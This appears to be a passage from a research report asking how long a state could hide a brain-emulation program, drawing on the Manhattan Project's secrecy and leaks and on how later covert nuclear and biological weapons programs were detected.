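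Some evidence comes from searches for Chinese scientists with military or weapons backgrounds. In 2018 Alex Joske, at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, used journal papers to identify Chinese military researchers who had worked with foreign universities. Some had claimed to work at an institute that seemed to exist only on paper. In 2022 Strider Technologies, an American company that analyzes public records, counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and later returned to China. Both searches succeeded because their subjects had left public traces in papers or job titles, and both found many of them years after they had moved. Neither tested the harder task of finding someone who has left no new traces.

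A halt in scientists' publications is therefore better grounds for suspicion than for confirmation. It is also slow to show, because papers appear a year or more after the work they describe, and an analyst would want to see at least two or three missing years before drawing a conclusion. A rival relying on this evidence alone would probably take three to five years to suspect a program. That is soon enough to matter if the program lasts well over a decade, but the method would miss a program whose scientists kept publishing.

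Shared data might give an earlier warning than papers. The MICrONS map changes every quarter, and proofreading systems keep a history of each correction, so the organizers of a shared project can tell within months that a team has stopped contributing. But these records cover only people who have joined such projects.

### Working without the open field

A state can learn from the field without taking part in it, which weakens the case for relying on silence. FlyWire built its map from images that another group had put in the public domain. Brown and colleagues released their proofreading decisions and code. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, announced that they were sharing the genetic constructs, methods and data behind the barcodes for research use. A closed group could train its software and proofreaders on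 the same material as everyone else without contacting the people who published it.

Some states could also train specialists at home. In China, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences led by Du Jiulin is mapping the zebrafish brain with both light and electron microscopes, and a group at Fudan University builds large brain simulations. Students who trained in such laboratories and went straight into a secret program would have published little, so few foreigners would notice their absence. Proofreaders would be easier to train, since FlyWire and other projects have taught volunteers to proofread.

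Software could replace some of the rest. Anyone can download the best models in Li and colleagues' tests, which needed only a few thousand labeled examples to match purpose-built networks on images of familiar species. A state program could run them on its own computers, without sending brain images to a foreign company that might wonder about them. With good enough software, the largest group of people in the program would shrink to a few specialists who check the hardest cases.

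These arguments apply mainly to work done on a screen. Preparing tissue is a manual craft, and Schons writes that the field depends on tacit knowledge built up over years or decades of hands-on training. Published protocols give the chemicals and timings, but reading them does not make a newcomer good at the work. Even the zebrafish team, among the most experienced in the world, needed hundreds of attempts.

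Zanichelli and colleagues say that the larger a brain is, the harder it is to cut into slabs a millimeter thick. A closed program would have to solve this problem with its own staff, and each failed attempt would use up another brain and more time.

Poor tissue preparation would also increase the need for proofreaders. Zanichelli and colleagues identify damage such as missing sections as a primary cause of the errors that people have to correct by hand, and poor alignment between sections can prevent software from following the thinnest branches. A program that replaced experienced technicians with beginners would therefore need more proofreaders or better software. Both the 84-fold gain claimed for PATHFINDER and the high scores on familiar tissue came from images that experts had prepared.

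The number of skilled people a program would need is a matter of judgment. If one technician could look after ten of the faster light microscopes, the 900 machines in the human program would need 90 people on duty at a time, or about 450 in all to cover nights, weekends and holidays. The mouse program might need 100, including those who stain and cut the tissue. Most could be recent graduates, but either program would need a few dozen people with long experience, and for now such people are few enough to count. Anyone who has prepared brain tissue for large connectomes probably belongs to the core group of 500 or trained with one of its members.

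A state that already has several of these specialists could build a mouse program around them, and it might be years before their absence from the journals looked unusual. A state without them would have to recruit abroad or send students to foreign laboratories, and either way people outside its control would know who had learned the skills and where they had gone.

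## How far the Manhattan Project stayed secret

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States between 1942 and 1945, also depended on a small number of specialists whose colleagues abroad knew them by name. It is the usual example of a vast scientific program that a government kept secret. The United States kept it from the American public, most of the project's own workers and, as far as anyone can tell, Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union, which had a British report on the feasibility of a bomb months before the US Army took charge of the work.

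### How the secrecy worked

Scientists began the secrecy themselves. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard tried in early 1939 to stop physicists in the democracies from publishing on uranium fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, rejected the idea at first but later agreed to a delay. A French team published anyway, and the plan collapsed. In June 1940, as the German army overran France, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send papers on fission to a small committee before printing them. They agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission. According to APS News (2024), *Physical Review* printed many of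 the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, only in April 1946.

The government then added its own rules. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, traces compartmentalization to June 1940, when uranium research came under a new defense committee that had adopted the army's and navy's security regulations. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project from September 1942, made compartmentalization central to his security system. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), repeats the physicist Henry Smyth's joke that the rules forbade him to talk to himself because he headed two divisions.

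Groves put the main work at three remote sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. The project's name also did not reveal its purpose. The Army names its engineer districts after their location, and the first headquarters was on Broadway in New York, so the bomb program became the Manhattan Engineer District. The Oak Ridge plants had labels such as K-25 and Y-12.

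The Army hid the project's cost of about $2 billion in its wartime budget and told very few members of Congress. Monthly figures from an official history, which Groves's biographer Robert S. Norris posted under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), show spending peaking at $111 million in August 1944 and totaling about $1.7 billion by the end of July 1945. Wellerstein points out that the United States spent about $300 billion on the war, so the bomb came to less than 1 percent. The same sum would have been much harder to hide in peacetime.

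Newspapers cooperated voluntarily. The Office of Censorship sent editors long lists of topics to avoid and could rebuke an editor who ignored them, but it had no power to fine anyone. The project's own investigators, who had eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena, checked employees' backgrounds and followed up reports of careless talk. Until the end of 1943, some of them worked inside the Pentagon under the cover name Investigation Review Branch and answered in practice to Groves.

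### Careless talk and the press

The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. That figure understates how many people could have talked, because turnover was high. About a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford and a sixth of those at Oak Ridge left every month. Wellerstein counts some 610,000 hires by the end of 1946 and estimates that about 485,000 people, or roughly one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945.

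Most Manhattan Project workers had no idea what they were making. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*, Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, recalls asking at his job interview what he would be working on and being told only that it was secret. Americans learned about the bomb on August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, compares the plant, payroll and workforce that Americans then discovered with those of the country's automobile industry.

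Even so, many people talked. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), from the Federation of American Scientists, cites the project's official history, which recorded more than 1,500 cases of secret information reaching unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the 1,500 leaks were unintentional. In 1943 investigators looked into several Protestant ministers in the South whose sermons had mentioned the devastating energy of uranium-235, the isotope used in one type of bomb. They traced the phrase to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

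The investigators counted leaks from September 1943. If the count stopped at the end of the war, and the project employed an average of about 100,000 people over those two years, they recorded roughly one leak for every 130 person-years of work. The true rate was higher, because the count missed conversations that no one reported. But most of the recorded leaks were harmless, so not every one gave a rival a chance to learn the secret.

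The worst press leak, in Wellerstein's judgment, came in March 1944, when John Raper, a *Cleveland Press* columnist who had vacationed in New Mexico, wrote about a fenced "mystery city" at Los Alamos. He put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director, reported rumors of huge explosions, and described mechanics who passed a half-made part from one to the next so that none saw it finished. He also repeated a story that Oppenheimer was inventing a ray to stop aircraft engines. Groves blocked further stories, including one that *Time* had planned, and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

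The head of security at Los Alamos thought Raper had based his article on local gossip and an entry in *Who's Who*. Thousands of local construction workers had worked on the site, and one resident had told the post's commander that everyone in Santa Fe knew there was a scientific project on the hill. People stopped asking about it after several months of learning nothing new. A spy who read the article would have known where to look. As far as Wellerstein can tell, no German or Japanese agent followed up on it, and he attributes much of the project's success to luck.

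### Flerov and the silent journals

In 1940, Georgy Flerov and another Soviet physicist discovered spontaneous fission, the rare splitting of a uranium nucleus without a neutron to set it off. According to Wellerstein's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Flerov noticed in 1942 that nobody was publishing on fission, not even to cite his own discovery, and concluded that the Americans had a secret program. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* reports that he then wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, with pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, and when he got no answer he wrote to Stalin.

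Flerov was right, but the silence was weaker evidence than he thought. The journals had gone quiet in the summer of 1940, when American fission research consisted of a few university groups and a government committee that did very little. Breit's censorship reflected physicists' fear of Germany, and the factories came two years later. A reader who drew Flerov's conclusion in late 1940 would have been wrong, because no large program existed yet. The silence was also public knowledge. While the giant cyclotron at Berkeley was still half-built, TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret and that *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out monthly instead of twice a month.

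The inference also seems to have changed little. A New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* says it is unclear whether Flerov's letter would have made a difference on its own, because by then Soviet intelligence had stolen much more revealing documents. The museum adds that no one knows whether Stalin ever saw the letter. German physicists had the same journals but missed the clue. Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission, remarked only after the war in Europe was over that British and American journals had carried nothing on uranium fission since January 1940.

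Flerov's case suggests that neuroscience journals could also go quiet suddenly because connectomics laboratories had agreed among themselves to hold back results they thought dangerous. The journals would look the same as if a state had hired the authors. Flerov also had an advantage over someone searching the literature generally, because he knew exactly which papers other physicists should have been writing in reply to his own.

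### The Soviet spies

Soviet intelligence learned of the bomb through Britain. In July 1941 a British government committee concluded in the Maud Report that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium and could be ready within a few years. Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) that the report reached Moscow in October 1941. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of a group of Soviet agents recruited at Cambridge. Also in October, Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science administrator, briefed the president on the report's findings and received his approval to continue. If discovery means learning that the British and Americans thought a bomb was possible, the detection lag for the Soviet Union, the rival that later mattered most, was therefore close to zero.

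The most damaging information came from inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked there with the British team from 1944, told Soviet intelligence that plutonium made in a reactor splits spontaneously at a high rate, so a simple bomb made from it would go off too early and fizzle. Holloway says this was entirely new to the Soviet scientists, who had no plutonium to measure. In June 1945 Fuchs gave a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who came to Los Alamos in his teens, passed on information about the same design, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied sketches of parts he had worked on. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed the American design.

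The project's security officers did not know how much had leaked. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a 1944 page of the project's internal history, which claims that prompt investigation had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and Hall's spying became public only in 1995, when the American government released Soviet cables that its codebreakers had read decades earlier. A state running a secret program may believe it has kept its secret long after a rival has read its plans, so its officials' confidence is no evidence of whether the secret is safe.

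Stalin was slow to use what he knew. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the British material was a trap, and the German army was approaching Moscow. Nearly a year passed before Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. In 1944 Kurchatov, who led it, complained to Beria about the "colossal development of this work abroad" in a letter translated by the Wilson Center. In *Letter from Boris Merkulov* (1944), dated October 2, Merkulov told Beria that state security was still gathering more detailed information on foreign uranium work. Yet Holloway estimates that the Soviet project had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945. Stalin made it the state's highest priority on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

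The Manhattan Project did not stay secret in the way an emulation program would need to, because a rival able to respond learned of it before it succeeded. The United States was still the only country with atomic bombs for four years. The Soviet Union knew about the project, but it was fighting for survival and its leaders doubted the reports they read. A rival at peace, with money to spare and its own neuroscientists, would have fewer reasons to delay its response.

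### What Germany and Japan knew

Germany was ignorant of much of the Manhattan Project, though not all of it. The main evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where British officers held ten German nuclear scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, guessed that some American amateur had bluffed the government. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker did not think the bomb had anything to do with uranium. Some of the ten may have suspected that the British were listening, and not all of them spoke, so the recordings cannot show what every German official knew.

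A message from early 1945 supports the same conclusion. In February the FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover, told the White House that German intelligence had sent questions to an agent whom the FBI secretly controlled. The Germans wanted to know where the Americans made heavy water, which laboratories handled large quantities of uranium, and how they shielded workers from neutrons. Wellerstein reads these as the questions of someone trying to build a reactor. They also show that whoever asked them did not know that the Americans had already built huge reactors at Hanford that used graphite instead of heavy water.

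Although Flerov had inferred from the physicists' silence that a program existed, that silence also helped to put the Germans on the wrong track. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but his department's senior physicist persuaded him to do so. German scientists then measured carbon themselves, got it wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

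Some rumors reached Germany. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, says that German physicists suspected that Britain or the United States had a bomb project, though no German spy entered it. Heisenberg told his companions at Farm Hall that in July 1944 an official had asked him whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Norris reports that a few weeks earlier Groves had approved a false message to Berlin through captured German agents. It named a few people at universities who were doing minor research and had nothing to do with the project. Groves thought the Germans were more likely to believe in a small academic effort than in none. The two events may be connected, but no document links them.

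German espionage also failed for reasons that an emulation program could not count on with its rivals. Allied counterintelligence had turned or caught most of Germany's spies. German scientists, Wellerstein finds, believed they were well ahead of everyone else and saw little reason to check. Japan had a modest atomic program and heard rumors, according to OSTI, but no Japanese agent got into the project either. The evidence on Japan is thinner than the evidence on Germany, so it deserves less weight.

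### What compartmentalization cost

Groves put finishing the bomb quickly ahead of secrecy. Security officers knew that Oppenheimer had given money to causes the Communist Party supported, and that his wife, brother and sister-in-law had been Communists. In June 1943 the officer investigating Oppenheimer reported that he might still have links to the party and listed replacing him as one option. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the following month because he considered him essential. Groves later said that all decisions on security, including clearances, had to follow from the need to finish the bomb.

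The two men also disagreed about how much the scientists at Los Alamos could tell one another. Groves wanted to keep the groups there apart, as he did elsewhere. Oppenheimer and the physicists he was recruiting argued that nobody could design a new kind of weapon without hearing about the other groups' difficulties. Within the laboratory Oppenheimer largely got his way, and he held regular meetings where the scientific staff could discuss the laboratory's main problems. In return the scientists accepted censored mail, restricted travel and near isolation. Edward Condon, the associate director, resigned after about six weeks in the spring of 1943 and complained that the concern with security was extreme.

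The need for open discussion became clear in 1944. Physicists at Los Alamos found that reactor-made plutonium fissioned spontaneously so often that the planned plutonium bomb, which fired one piece of metal into another, would not work. Within weeks, Oppenheimer reorganized much of the laboratory to work on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. This work required experts in explosives, metals, electronics and theory to discuss the same problem with one another. Their openness helped the laboratory change course quickly, but it also allowed Fuchs, who worked on the theory of implosion, to see the whole design.

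Secrecy could harm even routine work. Richard Feynman, who supervised a group of young technicians doing calculations at Los Alamos, said in a lecture years later that they finished three problems in nine months while they knew nothing of the purpose. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months. Some of the improvement must have come from practice, and Feynman may have exaggerated. He also recalled that workers at Oak Ridge had been storing enriched uranium in amounts that could have started a chain reaction, because no one had told them it was dangerous to keep too much in one place.

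Secrecy also hid useful results from allies. Two of the three French physicists who had published in 1939 escaped to Britain the next year and continued to work with heavy water. British scientists followed their lead and thought carbon an unlikely choice because they did not have Fermi's measurement. Szilard, who had done more than anyone to start the censorship, claimed after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by more than a year. His dislike of Groves may have influenced this claim, which cannot be tested.

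### How an emulation program compares

An electron microscopy program for a human brain would resemble the Manhattan Project most closely, but it would be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project was. Oak Ridge and Hanford were built in open country before satellites could photograph them. Their construction would stand out in commercial satellite images today, as would a hall for 19,000 microscopes. The mouse program and the faster version of the light microscopy program are far smaller than any of the wartime plants and would not need a secret city, so the lessons of the 1940s for them are more about people than buildings.

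Many people kept the secret willingly because their country was at war. According to the official history, secrecy rested largely on patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front, and investigators usually only reprimanded employees who had talked. Editors withheld stories although no law required them to. Scientists in an emulation program would have to hide research that might look like medicine to an outsider, perhaps from friends in countries at peace with their own. Many would also have moral doubts about copying a brain, especially a human one. An authoritarian state can replace consent with fear, as Stalin did, but frightened people also try to escape, and some take documents with them.

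The Manhattan Project had to keep its secret for three years, from the Army's takeover to Hiroshima. The government then ended the secrecy itself by publishing a general technical account, the Smyth Report, six days after the first bomb. An emulation program would probably need well over a decade. If leaks came at the rate the Manhattan Project's investigators recorded, a staff of 1,000 working for ten years would produce about 75 cases of careless talk. Most would again be harmless. But the program would have no war to explain its fences and secretive jobs, and anyone who grew suspicious would have years to work out what it was doing.

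Some of the Manhattan Project's foreign-born scientists, including the refugees Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, pressed for secrecy before their American colleagues would accept it, because they had fled Hitler or expected to have to. Fuchs, who spied for the Soviets, was also a refugee from Hitler. But Hall and Greenglass, who spied too, were born in America, so investigators who paid special attention to scientists recently arrived from abroad were focusing on the wrong group to find them. OSTI attributes Soviet success mainly to ideological sympathy, which does not depend on nationality. In connectomics, where specialists are scarce and many have trained abroad, a program that excluded everyone with foreign ties might have too few people to do the work, and it could still miss a native-born scientist who thought the project wrong.

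Compartmentalization would protect an emulation program less well than it protected the Manhattan Project, because far fewer of its workers would be builders and machine operators. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most, against more than 120,000 elsewhere, so the project could hide its purpose from nearly all its workers. A human emulation program using light microscopy might have a few hundred technicians, a few hundred proofreaders and some dozens of senior scientists if software did most of the proofreading. They would all know that they were mapping a brain, and a large share would need to know why.

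A state could still divide the early stages, much as the Manhattan Project divided work at Oak Ridge, where operators ran the separation plants without knowing what they separated. One team can slice the tissue, another can image it, and a third can trace neurons through individual blocks without learning anything about the rest. A technician does not need to know how many other microscopes there are or what the data is for.

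Working out how neurons behave from their shape, connections and molecules is more like the work at Los Alamos. Nobody has solved the problem, so no manager could divide it into tasks in advance. If a model of a traced circuit falls silent when it should be active, the fault might be a lost section, a wrong join in the tracing, an error about which molecules sit at a synapse, or a bad assumption in the model. To find out, the modelers would have to ask the people who cut the tissue, traced the cells and recorded from living brains, and each would need to know what the others had done. The plutonium problem of 1944 required the same kind of exchange, even though it was a single unexpected result in a science that physicists already understood fairly well.

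The Soviet bomb program could manage without free exchange among its scientists because the Americans had already found the answers. Kurchatov read the stolen American reports, kept them from most of his staff and used them to steer the research. Many of his scientists thought another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for brilliant intuition. His scientists still had to check everything, since nobody could be sure that Fuchs had told the truth. No one has emulated a brain, so the head of a secret program would have no answers to hand down and would need specialists who could argue freely with one another, each of whom would know enough to leak as much as Fuchs did.

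## How later secret weapons programs were found

States that built weapons in secret after 1945 had to hide them from satellites and treaty inspectors, which the Manhattan Project never faced. Their record is the best available evidence on how long a government can hide a large technical program from its rivals. It is an imperfect guide to emulation, because everyone knew these weapons were possible and intelligence services were already looking for them.

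### Nine programs and their dates

The table below gives three dates for each discovery. Suspicion means that a foreign government had a specific reason to think the program existed. Confirmation means that it had evidence leaving little doubt, or that the state running the program admitted it. Exposure means that the public heard of it. A program's start is harder to date, since a government may decide on it years before construction begins. The table uses the start of construction for a single site and the start of organized work for a wider program.

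| Program | Start | Foreign suspicion | Confirmation | Public exposure | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona reactor, Israel | early 1958 | summer 1960 | December 1960 | December 1960 | an American businessman, a visiting professor, attachés' photographs |
| Nuclear weapons, South Africa | 1974 | August 1977 | March 1993 | test site 1977, bombs 1993 | Soviet satellite images of a test site, then the government's own announcement |
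| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | about 1973 | 1979–80 | October 1989 | 1992 | an anthrax outbreak, then a defector |
| Calutrons, Iraq | 1982 | about June 1991 | July 1991 | July 1991 | a defector and inspectors after a lost war |
| Centrifuges, Libya | 1995 | about 2000 | October 2003 | December 2003 | informants in the supplier's network, a ship's cargo |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | about 2000 | by 2002 | February 2003 | August 2002 | an exile opposition group, then inspectors |
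| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | about 2006 | about 2007 | September 2009 | September 2009 | Western intelligence services |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | about 2005 | spring 2007 | September 2007 | photographs from inside the building |
| Centrifuges, North Korea | late 1990s | by 2002 | November 2010 | accusation 2002, plant 2010 | purchases abroad, then North Korea's own display |

The Dimona dates come from *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015). Most of the others come from American and British government statements, histories of the programs, and reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Dates marked "about" could be off by a year or two.

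In five of the nine cases, the decisive evidence came from people with access or from pictures taken inside. Libya's program was exposed through its supplier, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold uranium-enrichment centrifuges to several governments. American and British intelligence had sources in his network, and in October 2003 the authorities diverted a German ship bound for Libya and found centrifuge parts on board. A microscope maker could expose an emulation program in a similar way.

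North Korea showed its centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear center, to a group of American scientists that included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. IAEA inspectors had worked at Yongbyon until April 2009, and satellites photographed the site regularly, but outsiders learned what the building contained only when North Korea let the scientists in.

### Iraq's calutrons

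Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and so had promised not to make nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied. Iraq then looked for a way to make bomb material without a reactor, and by 1982 its scientists were working on calutrons.

A calutron fires a beam of electrically charged uranium through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter isotope, uranium-235, slightly more than that of the more common uranium-238, so the two land in separate collectors. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge used calutrons to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States soon gave up the method because it took so much electricity and labor, and later published much of the design.

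Western analysts knew that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, and in the late 1980s they followed Iraqi attempts to buy centrifuge technology. They were not looking for calutrons, because few expected a state to use a method from the 1940s. Iraq's main calutron plant, at Tarmiya near Baghdad, was a group of very large buildings with a planned power load of roughly 100 megawatts, close to the lower estimate for a plant that scanned a human brain by electron microscopy. Satellites photographed Tarmiya, but analysts did not recognize its purpose. It lay inside a larger military zone and lacked the separate security fence they associated with nuclear sites.

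Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret program. They visited about twice a year, and in November 1990 they checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel and reported nothing missing. Under the rules of the time, they visited only sites that Iraq had declared. At Tuwaitha, the nuclear center where they did much of their work, Iraqi scientists were developing calutrons in other buildings.

When the air war began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear targets, according to the US Air Force's survey of the campaign. Inspectors later found more than 20 nuclear sites. Accounts differ on which clue came first. Laboratories are said to have found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha. An Iraqi engineer defected to American forces and described the program. In late June 1991 inspectors led by David Kay followed a convoy of trucks carrying calutron parts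 from a military base near Fallujah and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the program on July 7.

Iraq hid its calutrons for nine years, but those at Tarmiya produced less than a kilogram of slightly enriched uranium, and a bomb takes many kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The secret came out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with unusual powers. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, the calutrons might have stayed hidden for several more years.

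Analysts who watched only for large orders of electron microscopes could overlook a light microscopy program in the same way.

### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union hid a far larger program for longer. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. About a year later it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Its institutes made vaccines and medicines, but some also worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox for the military. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, put its staff at about 30,000 in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard*.

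The first strong sign came from an accident in a different part of the program. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Reports in the Russian émigré press reached Western governments within months, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. From then on, American intelligence agencies suspected the laboratory but could not prove it was the source.

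The cover story was credible because people can catch anthrax by eating or handling diseased animals, and the region had a history of outbreaks in livestock. When Soviet physicians presented their case to American scientists in 1988, several, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. Meselson's own team disproved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, by mapping where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory.

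Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, confirmed the Soviet biological weapons program when he defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989. Western intelligence services already knew of many of the institutes he described but had not understood how much of the weapons work took place there. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied any offensive work and gave civilian explanations for the equipment. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

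A defector confirmed the program sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded and ten years after the outbreak. By then the Soviet Union had built the most advanced biological weapons program in the world. An emulation program would have similar buildings and equipment, and could as readily be explained as medical research. But Biopreparat's staff lived under police surveillance in a country that few of them could leave, and Pasechnik defected on a rare trip abroad. A state with more open borders would give far more people the chance to defect.

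### Syria's reactor

In about 2001, Syria began building a reactor at al-Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates. North Korea helped, and the design closely followed that of the Yongbyon reactor, which made the plutonium for North Korea's bombs. The builders added outer walls and a roof that hid the resemblance.

American intelligence had noticed contacts between Syrian and North Korean nuclear officials, and by about 2005 its analysts had found the building in satellite images. They could see that it was large and isolated, but they could not tell what it was for. In the spring of 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside and around the building during construction. According to press accounts, Israeli agents had copied them from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. The photographs showed the top of the reactor, with its fuel channels laid out as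 at Yongbyon, and one showed the Syrian official beside a manager from the North Korean plant.

American analysts now had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but only low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they could not find a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. Israel bombed the reactor on September 6, 2007, before it began operating. Vipin Narang, a political scientist then at MIT who studies how states acquire nuclear weapons, told MIT News that nobody had expected Syria to hide such a reactor above ground, and that Syria's president had come within weeks of finishing it.

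A reactor that has never run releases no radioactive gas or warm water, so instruments that detect working reactors would have found nothing. Analysts took about four years to pick out the Syrian building in satellite images and could not tell what it was, but the photographs showed at once that it was a reactor. Syria cleared the ruins within weeks and built over them. Inspectors who visited in 2008 still found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

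### Where Iran stands in 2026

Iran's nuclear program has been public for 24 years, and inspectors still have not located one of its enrichment plants. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. In a confidential report of November 13, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA says that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the bombing targets.

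A second war began on February 28, 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but have had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent a bomb needs, and nobody outside Iran knows for certain what happened to it. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran denies seeking a bomb.

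Satellites continue to show activity that outsiders cannot explain. Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, saw movement there in satellite images, but inspectors did not know what was happening inside. The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026) describes how the Institute for Science and International Security detected another underground site, midway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. The institute dates the first signs of work to mid-December 2025. Its analysis, published by late November 2026, could conclude only that a nuclear purpose could not be ruled out. A private organization with commercial images can now notice a construction project within a year in a closely watched country, but it still needs other evidence to tell what the building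 is for.

### Warnings that analysts discounted

American officials held evidence of Israel's reactor at Dimona for more than two years before they understood it. In April 1958 David Bergmann, who chaired Israel's atomic energy commission, told an American diplomat that Israel planned an experimental reactor. Analysts assumed he meant the small research reactor that an American company had begun building at Soreq that January. The embassy's report went into a file on research and development instead of the one on atomic energy, where a specialist would have looked for it.

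In June 1959 Norway's foreign ministry told an American atomic energy official that Norway had agreed to sell Israel heavy water. A memo about this did not reach senior State Department officials until December 1960. A report about a site in the Negev desert reached intelligence channels in mid-1959, according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, but analysts discounted it because other claims in it were plainly untrue.

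In July 1960, an employee of the American company that had built the Soreq reactor made the first report that analysts eventually followed up. He had heard from an Israeli oil executive that French engineers were building a much larger reactor near Beersheba. The CIA drew up questions, but the State Department sent them to its embassies with only routine priority, and a French official flatly denied that France was involved.

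Israeli officials gave several explanations of the site. When the American ambassador flew near it in a helicopter, a treasury official told him it was a textile plant. The official later said he had made this up on the spot. Other Americans heard that it was for metallurgical research, a weather station or part of a new university. One Israeli official said it was a military installation and suggested asking the military attaché. An American diplomat put these answers side by side only in January 1961, a month after the discovery. A state that improvises its cover story risks contradictions like these, which an analyst can find with little effort by comparing what different visitors have heard.

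Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, provided the evidence that convinced Washington. While consulting in Israel in the autumn of 1960, he noticed that the Israelis he spoke to had orders to limit what they discussed, and he concluded that they were working on a large secret reactor. The American intelligence agencies then pieced together their earlier reports, and on December 8 they estimated that a major purpose of Dimona was to make plutonium for weapons. In a post-mortem, the agencies concluded that they could have known at least a year earlier if they had interpreted their information properly.

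Some former officials instead told Cohen they believed that people in Washington had known about Dimona and kept quiet. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, recalled that analysts thought the site was probably nuclear by the time President Eisenhower saw spy-plane pictures of the excavation in 1958, and that Eisenhower did not react. Cohen and Burr treat the matter as open. If Brugioni was right, analysts suspected the site within months.

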